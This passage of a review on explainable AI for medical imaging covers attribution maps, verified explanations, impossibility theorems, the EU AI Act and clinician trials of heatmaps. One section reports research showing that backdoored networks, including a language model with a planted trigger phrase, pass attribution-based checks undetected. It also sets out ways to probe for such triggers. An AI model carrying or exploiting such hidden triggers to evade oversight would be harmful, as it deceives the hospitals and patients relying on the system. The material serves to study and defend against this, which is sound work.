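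A second theorem shows that when a feature varies only slightly in the test data, the results of the checks still differ very little. Shakhovska and colleagues stress that the proof establishes only that such pairs exist, not that deployed models typically contain such a feature. They point out, however, that a planted backdoor has exactly this form.

The deletion test isn't part of the class, because it runs the network on altered images that never occur in the test data. It could therefore tell $f$ and $f'$ apart, but only if one of the alterations happened to create the bar. Blacking out pixels can't create a bright bar, and random noise would almost never produce one. Without the bar, the two networks give the same outputs at every step, so any given map gets the same deletion and insertion scores on both. However, the zero baseline might accidentally set off a trigger that looks like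 a black patch.

Most attribution maps don't reveal the bar either. The table shows the score that the bar gets on a test image, where $v = 0$. The second column uses the term $Wv$ from the proof. The third uses a term that stays at zero until the bar is at least half as bright as on the new scanner. This term is closer to how units in a neural network behave. Both terms add $W$ to the score when $v = 1$.

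| Method | Added term $Wv$ | Added term $2W\max(0,\, v - 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $W$ | 0 |
| Gradient averaged over noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ | $W$ | about $0.001\,W$ |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion with a black patch | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with a bright bar | $-W$ | $-W$ |

With the threshold, only the baseline that already contains the bar reveals it clearly, and nobody would choose that baseline unless they already suspected the bar. Every other method produces nearly the same map for the network with the bar detector as for the network without it, so the two networks also get nearly the same robustness, localization and deletion scores.

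Shakhovska and colleagues report this limit as a boundary case. They adapted a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to predict whether Telegram messages would be widely forwarded, and planted a rare trigger phrase in some of the training messages of one class. When a fifth of that class's training messages contained the phrase, adding it to other messages produced the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time. Coverage on clean messages stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. Integrated Gradients maps of clean messages didn't reveal the trigger either, because those messages didn't contain it.

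Their framework for practical use is the competence envelope, the set of operating conditions $\omega$ under which predictions and explanations are both good enough:

$$K = \{\omega : C(\omega) \ge 1 - \alpha \ \text{ and } \ F(\omega) \ge 1 - \beta\}$$

Here $C$ is the coverage. The conditions include how far the data have drifted since training and the amount of training data. In experiments with a simple text classifier, the two requirements failed for different reasons. Coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May as the topics of the messages changed, but it hardly depended on the size of the training set. The date had little effect on the explanations, which changed markedly when the training set shrank from 4,000 messages to 300. This is good evidence that monitoring only the predictions misses problems.

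The envelope, though, gives less protection against shortcuts than its name suggests. In the experiments, fidelity is the similarity between the model's overall attribution profile and a reference profile, so a reference model that already relied on the hospital's marker would get a perfect score. The envelope's distance limit of 0.20 would also have missed one of the paper's own attacks. When Shakhovska and colleagues planted a cue in the simple classifier's training data, the attacker's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, but the distance from the reference profile rose only from 0.10 to 0.18.

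They conclude that detecting this kind of failure requires access to the model's internals, and suggest audits at the vendor when hospitals lack that access. The proof supports this only for someone limited to the test data. A hospital that can send images to the network can add a bright bar to an old X-ray and see the answer change. It can also add other markers, text and implants, test images from scanners missing from the original data, and use an optimizer to search for small patches that flip the answer. None of these checks can prove that there is no other trigger, but each tests the network on images that the deletion curve doesn't cover.

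### Marked pixels that do not settle the answer

A deletion or insertion curve shows what the network outputs when the other pixels have one particular set of values, so it doesn't show whether the marked pixels would lead to the same answer if those values changed.

Suppose a network outputs "tumour" whenever $2a - 3b > 0$, where $a$ measures malignant-looking tissue and $b$ measures signs of a harmless inflammation, both between 0 and 1. On one slide $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the score is 2. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 2 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. The deletion curve is the best possible, because removing $a$ lowers the score to 0 and removing $b$ changes nothing. But $a = 1$ doesn't guarantee the answer "tumour", since with $b = 1$ the score would be −1. The absence of inflammation was therefore part of the reason for the answer, even though its attribution is 0.

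Formal explanations address this with a proof. An abductive explanation of a prediction is a set of features $\mathcal{X}$ that guarantees the prediction as long as those features keep their values, whatever the others do within a set of allowed changes $\Omega(x)$:

$$\forall x' \in \Omega(x): \quad \big(x'_i = x_i \ \text{ for all } i \in \mathcal{X}\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the prediction for } x' \text{ is the same as for } x$$

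The set of all features always qualifies, so researchers look for a minimal explanation, which loses the guarantee if they drop any feature. The result depends strongly on the allowed change, as the two-feature network shows.

| Each feature can change by up to | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Empty set (no allowed change alters the answer) |
| 0.5 | $a$ alone, or $b$ alone |
| 0.8 | $b$ alone |
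| 1 | $a$ and $b$ together |

At 0.8, the feature that guarantees the answer is the one to which the map gave a score of zero.

The row for 0.5 also shows why these explanations are hard to compute. Lowering $a$ by 0.5 reduces the score by at most 1, and raising $b$ by 0.5 reduces it by at most 1.5. Neither change alone can cancel the score of 2, but both together can. An algorithm therefore can't test every pixel separately and then release all those that pass. Older methods go through the pixels in sequence and use a verifier to check whether each one can vary along with those already released. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change alters the answer.

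FAME (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) releases pixels in batches. It bounds the network's output with linear functions, uses these bounds to add up each pixel's worst possible effect, and releases a batch if the total can't change the answer. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits from MNIST, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, FAME's explanations contained 122 of the 784 pixels on average and took 5.6 seconds. VERIX+, the best earlier method, needed 160 pixels and 57 seconds. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, however, FAME's explanations were slightly larger than VERIX+'s (333 features against 313). Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10.

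*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) applies the idea to networks with up to 230,000 non-linear units. Verifiers often run out of time on networks of this size, and older definitions count a pixel as part of the explanation when the verifier runs out of time on it. A verifier-optimal explanation sorts the pixels into three groups. Invariants can provably vary without changing the answer, counterfactuals are pixels for which the verifier found a change that alters the answer, and unknowns are pixels for which it ran out of time. The algorithm lets the unknowns vary in all later steps, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the answer.

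On three MNIST images, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, explanations for the largest network took 74 minutes each and contained 457 of the 784 pixels, including 207 counterfactuals. On CIFAR-10, an explanation took 109 minutes, compared with about seven hours under the older definition, which identified no counterfactuals. These networks had also been trained for provable robustness. An image from the 2025 study has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel needed its own query and every query ran to the 60-second time limit, one explanation would take about 35 days.

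A narrower guarantee can still be useful when one kind of error is much worse than the others. ViTaX (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*) lets the user choose a dangerous wrong answer, such as "60 kph" for a stop sign. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the network towards that answer, then proves how many of the top-ranked pixels can change by a given amount without the dangerous answer scoring higher than the right one. It varies only these pixels, so it measures the network's resilience to changes in them and doesn't prove that they are enough to determine the network's answer.

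Estimating stability by sampling takes much less computation than proving it. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) and Jin, Xue and colleagues' *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) both offer stability guarantees for the prediction rather than the map. They call an explanation stable if the model's answer from the marked features alone stays the same when some of the other features are restored. The 2023 method guarantees this for every possible addition up to a certain number of features, but it requires smoothing the classifier first. Jin and colleagues object that such methods need heavy smoothing and often give overly cautious guarantees. Their soft stability is the *probability* that the answer stays the same after a random addition, and one can estimate it for any model and any attribution method.

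The cost of the estimate doesn't depend on the size of the image. By a standard statistical bound, estimating a probability to within $e$ with confidence $1 - \delta$ takes at most

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2e^2}$$

random samples. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738 runs of the network, or about an eighth of what a single RISE map takes in the 2025 study. In exchange, the user gives up the worst case. A soft stability of 98% means that one random addition in fifty changes the answer, and an attacker could look for exactly those. For ordinary slides, where nobody is attacking the network, this is probably an acceptable loss, and it tests far more combinations than an insertion curve does. But restoring pixels of the same slide never introduces inflammation that wasn't there. To test for that, a hospital would have to fill the unmarked area with tissue from other slides.

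### What a map's scores do not imply

The zero that Integrated Gradients gave to $b$ is an example of a general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for certain methods, a user cannot infer from the sign or size of a feature's score how the network's output would change if the feature changed. The paper's main theorem has three conditions.

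The attribution method must be complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, satisfy both. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must include simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does.

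Suppose a user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near the input, for instance whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, and bases the decision only on the scores. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which she correctly recognizes each kind, in the worst case over all models in the class. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin toss does equally well.

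The proof changes the model at inputs the user isn't examining. With a single feature at $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, however $f$ behaves between those points. The following three functions are piecewise linear, with $f(0) = 0$.

| Value at $x = 0.8$ | Value at $x = 1$ | Score | Slope near $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
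| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two have the same positive score, but increasing the feature raises the output of one and lowers that of the other, so a positive score doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the output. The third reacts to the feature as strongly as the others but has a score of zero, so we can't infer from a zero that the network ignores the feature. That inference is particularly tempting on an X-ray, where a score of zero on a watermark would seem to show that the network doesn't use it.

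The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in very simple functions and in trained networks. For the family of curves $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. The plain gradient is provably reliable for sufficiently small changes, and simple local methods sometimes did better on tabular data. On images, no method they tested did much better than guessing, but they tested single pixels, and networks may react more predictably to larger regions.

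Grad-CAM, RISE and Occlusion aren't complete and linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but this isn't evidence that they are reliable. The theorem also doesn't limit what someone can learn by running the network on further inputs, as in the deletion test.

Two other papers find limits when features carry overlapping information, as neighbouring pixels nearly always do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rank the features differently. If one model relies more on the left half of a tumour and another more on the right half, a faithful ranking must either change between the models or leave the order of the two halves open. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with a single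 group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. For a pathologist, this would mean scoring whole clusters of cells rather than pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To establish how a network reacted to a feature, they made 20 copies of the input with different values of that feature and recorded the outputs. A hospital can check whether its network uses a watermark by running it on 20 copies of an X-ray with the watermark at different strengths. This takes 20 runs instead of the 6,000 needed for a RISE map, but it answers only the question about the watermark.

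## What high-stakes use requires of an explanation

An explanation has to show different things depending on who will use it and for what. For example, running a network on 20 copies of an X-ray can show a developer whether it reacts to a watermark, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know why a computer put her at the back of the queue. Developers use explanations to find faults before they release a system, and clinicians use them to judge a single decision. The person affected may need one to contest the decision, and a regulator may accept explanations as evidence that the system is safe.

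Developers can put up with many uninformative maps, as long as a few lead them to a fault they can confirm by experiment. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. "The network looks at the corner" is too vague, because almost no result would contradict it. "Covering the marker in the corner will lower the pneumonia score on most X-rays from this hospital" is better, because another team can repeat the experiment on new X-rays and might find the claim false. Faithfulness matters most for developers, and a poor localization score may even be a useful hint of a shortcut. Robustness helps them distinguish a real pattern from an accident of one image.

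A radiologist judging one decision needs the map to be right for the patient in front of her, so a good average score is not enough. Two of the three tests, the pixel certificate and the deletion curve, can be run on that patient's X-ray because they require only the image and the network. The localization test can't be run because it also requires an outline of the disease, which nobody has drawn yet. When the radiologist checks whether the red patch lies on something abnormal, she is running an informal localization test with her own opinion as the reference. If her first impression is wrong, a map that matches it will still look right to her.

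To contest a decision, a person needs to know what would have changed it. A faithful map is a start, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for some methods, one can't infer from a feature's score how the output would react to a change in that feature. Explanations can still help people without medical training. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* examined how lay people understand radiology reports. On tasks that both the participants and the AI had got wrong, participants moved to the right answer when they saw the explanation for the AI's wrong answer.

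A regulator needs evidence that covers every group of patients the system is meant for and that someone other than the vendor can reproduce. Tests of robustness, localization and faithfulness can all contribute, but average scores over photographs that a network classified confidently are of little use. The regulator would want separate scores for each type of scanner and patient, including cases where the network was unsure.

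### What laws and regulators ask for

Three articles of the EU's 2024 AI Act deal with explanations. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe what the system can provide to explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, to disregard or override it, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health,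 safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list includes emergency patient triage but not diagnostic imaging in general. A patient might therefore have this right when a hospital uses an X-ray tool for emergency triage, but not when it uses a similar tool to help with diagnosis.

An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the group in which the 2024 Act placed medical devices.

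The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes more explicitly, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, between explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators and those for pilots and air traffic controllers during operation. The applicant has to work out which outputs need an operational explanation, how detailed it should be and when it should appear. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications that build on this work.

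In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles under which developers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform together, rather than on the model alone. The device regulations define radiology triage software as software that "does not mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location" in the image, so a triage tool that displays a heatmap would probably need clearance as another type of device. For software that does mark suspicious areas, the regulations require test results showing that it improves image readers' performance.

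None of these texts names a measure of robustness, localization or faithfulness for attribution maps, or sets a passing score. Article 15 of the AI Act does require robustness, but it means that the system should keep working despite errors and attacks, not that its heatmaps should be stable. If a vendor reported that 80% of pixels were certified, a regulator would have no rule for deciding whether that was enough. The American requirement for marking software comes closest to a usable standard, but it concerns the readers rather than the map.

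### How clinicians use heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points.

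| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or prevented more than half of the drop in accuracy, but the trial rules out that they prevented all of it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop with explanations in a passage arguing that explanations can make an AI's errors harder to detect. But accuracy dropped more without explanations, so this trial gives no evidence that heatmaps worsened the drop.

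The result is more worrying because the heatmaps showed the fault. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A developer who compared these maps with outlines of the lungs would probably have noticed the problem quickly. The same map can therefore be good enough for finding faults before release but fail to protect a clinician judging one patient.

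Heatmaps did better in a smaller trial described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. OC Academy describes what appears to be the same trial, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with AI advice that was deliberately wrong by one category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating findings in breast images. Heatmaps cut junior readers' rate of automation bias from 41.7% to 20.0% of the manipulated cases. Even the most experienced readers made a biased decision in about one in six.

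The source of the errors may explain much of the difference between the two trials. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the faulty model produced both the wrong answer and the heatmap. In the mammography trial, the researchers altered the model's advice after it was generated. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, the heatmaps still reflected a working model and could conflict with the false rating. In a hospital, the answer and the heatmap normally come from the same network, so the trial by Jabbour and colleagues is probably the better guide to hospital use.

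Other experiments suggest that explanations make people more likely to follow advice, whether or not it is right. A 2024 press release from the Radiological Society of North America compares local explanations, which highlight part of the image, with global ones, which show similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% and 26.1% accurate. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, overall accuracy would be about 86% with local explanations and 79% with global ones, but physicians using local explanations would still be wrong in about three-quarters of the cases the AI got wrong.

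Text explanations don't seem to help people override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without text explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most of the studies tested attribution maps, and 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, and two had mixed or null results. Both positive studies used explanations that make the clinician compare alternatives. One presented evidence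 for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases.

The review also describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons grading brain tumours on MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with AI predictions, and 88.5% accurate when SmoothGrad maps were added, but the improvement from adding the maps was not significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect.

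Better attribution methods might not fix this. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 mammography experiment, included 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. According to Ud Din and colleagues, heatmaps didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a noisy attribution method can't have caused the failure. However, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians with explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

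Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students who saw chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation or none. Half of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, and participants trusted 50% of the wrong ones. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses and scored 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.24 for no explanation. But participants saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each kind of explanation, so the ranking may partly reflect which X-rays were harder.

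### Better maps, better validation or different models

Anani and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues, and Rudin draw different conclusions about what high-stakes users should do.

Anani and colleagues want to measure and certify the maps, then give them to experts. They claim in their impact statement that certified maps reduce the risk of misleading explanations and support better decisions "when paired with expert oversight". This proposal has much in its favour, since vendors already supply heatmaps, and a map that greys out its unstable parts is less misleading than one that colours everything. Testing also lets a buyer reject methods that fail badly, such as one that produces the same pattern for every image. And if heatmaps really halved the rate of automation bias among junior mammography readers, an expert can sometimes use them to catch an error.

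However, this position depends on experts noticing when a map or an answer is wrong, which none of the three tests measures. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with deliberately wrong AI ratings. Wrong ratings cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment didn't test heatmaps, but it shows how much experts' judgement can depend on a system they are supposed to oversee. Anani and colleagues didn't test their certified maps on people, so it isn't known whether grey areas make users more cautious.

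Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explanations can't justify decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows where the evidence was in an image but doesn't identify it, so people assume it was whatever they find plausible. Users also can't tell whether the explanation for a given patient is correct. Ghassemi et al. recommend validating the system thoroughly instead, on data from the hospital that developed it and from elsewhere. Medicine already accepts drugs whose mechanism is only partly understood if good trials show that they work.

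According to interviews in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions and so find local errors, but it didn't let them check how the system got from the lesions to a stage. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians failed to act on maps that revealed a fault. Outside data are essential for validating such systems because, as *Mask of Truth* explains, shortcuts can inflate a model's measured performance until someone tests it elsewhere.

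Shakhovska and colleagues proved that a flawed model can pass the same validation as a sound one. This is a serious objection to relying on validation alone, although most heatmaps would miss the flaw too. The same researchers also built a monitor that uses only unlabelled incoming data to detect when a system is operating outside the conditions it was tested under. When the system declined to answer outside those conditions, its error fell by 28%. Validation followed by such monitoring partly addresses the objection without explaining individual decisions.

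Validation is also not enough for someone who has a right to an explanation. A rejected applicant who is told that the system is right 95% of the time still doesn't know whether it was right about her. Ghassemi and colleagues do accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find problems. They disagree with Anani and colleagues mainly about whether a clinician should use a map to judge one patient.

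In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Rudin (2019) objects to explaining black boxes at all. If a separate explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell which ones. In one of her examples, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for a photograph of a husky. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. For data with meaningful features, such as age and criminal record, a short list of rules predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts. She suggests that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally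 well.

Her case is harder to make for images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a promising attempt for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The model adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so the patches it displays are the ones that contributed most to its total. Six ophthalmologists, including three of the study's authors, graded images without help from the model, with its prediction, and with both its prediction and up to 12 boxes around these patches. The study reports gains in speed and accuracy, but it is small, and its authors did not formally calculate how many readers they needed.

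Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had less success with another interpretable design. Their model estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Nine sonographers and one doctor each judged 65 images, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and then with the explanation too. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The last improvement was not significant, and some participants did worse with explanations than without them. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants became more confident, but their trust in the model didn't increase.

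The model's own average error was only 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by always accepting its answer. The task was unusual, because sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye. Even so, the study shows that an explanation can be part of how the model computes its answer and still be of little use to the reader. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants lost confidence in the model because its comparisons didn't match their own way of judging age.

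Interpretable models are the best option when they perform as well as the alternatives, because they don't need a separate explanation that might not match the model. They still need validation and tests of how people use them.

### A safety argument for a triage tool

A safety argument, or safety case, links each claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. Suppose a hospital wants a tool that flags chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung, moves them to the front of the radiologists' queue, and shows a heatmap on each one. The vendor claims that the heatmap helps radiologists dismiss false alarms without making them overlook disease. This claim depends on several others.

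| Claim | Evidence needed | What the three tests contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The map hardly changes between two similar X-rays of the same patient | Maps of repeated X-rays, or of X-rays with realistic detector noise | Little, because the certificate covers much smaller changes |
| On correct alarms, the map marks the collapsed lung | Comparison with radiologists' outlines, with small collapses scored separately | Localization supports this directly |
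| The network's answer depends on the marked area | Deletion with several baselines and an equally large control area | Faithfulness supports this for the images tested |
| The network responds to the collapsed lung and not to a chest drain beside it | X-rays with the drain edited in or out, and error rates for untreated patients | Nothing |
| These results hold for new scanners and other patients | Repeated tests at other hospitals, and monitoring after release | Nothing, unless someone repeats them there |
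| Radiologists dismiss false alarms faster or more reliably with the map | A trial with radiologists that includes false alarms | Nothing |
| The map doesn't make them overlook a real collapse or a second disease | The same trial, with misleading maps and X-rays that show two diseases | Nothing |
| Patients whom the tool fails to flag come to no harm | Sensitivity for each group of patients, and a time limit for reading every X-ray | Nothing, because nobody sees a map in time |

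A dangerous tool could still pass the three tests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year and 100 of them show a collapsed lung. In 80 of these, the patient already has a drain. A network that has mainly learned to detect drains flags 78 of the 80 treated patients but only 8 of the 20 untreated ones. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, which may look acceptable, but it is only 40% for the untreated patients, who most need a quick diagnosis.

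If the vendor tests the maps on correctly flagged X-rays, 78 of the 86 test images will come from patients with a drain. Because the drain lies beside the collapsed lung, the maps for these patients can pass all three tests. The results won't include the 12 untreated patients whom the tool missed.

X-rays that the triage software doesn't flag stay in the ordinary queue, and the lack of a flag may make the radiologist less careful when she reaches them. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A missing flag is a less explicit signal, but a radiologist who knows that the software has checked an X-ray could react the same way.

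The vendor can test for this weakness by measuring sensitivity separately in untreated patients. If the tool flags $n$ of them in a row, the 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is $0.05^{1/n}$. To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, it has to flag 29 in a row. This hospital sees only 20 such patients a year, so collecting the cases there would take almost a year and a half, and the vendor would do better to combine data from several hospitals. The test doesn't require a heatmap or any suspicion about the drain, as long as the records show who had already received treatment.

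Localization cannot be scored on false alarms, because there is no collapsed lung to outline. Yet these are images the heatmap is meant to help with. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 X-rays without a collapsed lung, it produces 495 false alarms, or 85% of everything it flags. The deletion test still applies to them. Suppose it confirms that the network reacted to a fold of skin that resembles the edge of a lung. The radiologist might recognize the marked fold as skin, or the map might persuade her that the lung has collapsed. The map is equally faithful in both cases, so only a trial with radiologists can show which happens more often.

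The trial also has to include real collapses for which the map marks the wrong place. A radiologist who learns to dismiss alarms with odd-looking maps will get through the false ones quickly, but she will eventually dismiss a real one. Jabbour and colleagues studied 457 clinicians, and their estimate of the heatmaps' effect was still uncertain by about five points in either direction. A hospital with ten radiologists couldn't detect an effect of that size, so the vendor would have to run the trial at many hospitals.

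The hospital wouldn't need such a trial if it didn't show the heatmap to radiologists. The vendor would use the maps only during development, to look for suspicious patterns and test each one by editing X-rays. The safety argument would no longer depend on the map helping radiologists judge an alarm or never misleading them. It would still need evidence that the tool finds untreated patients, works on new scanners and doesn't delay care for the people it fails to flag.
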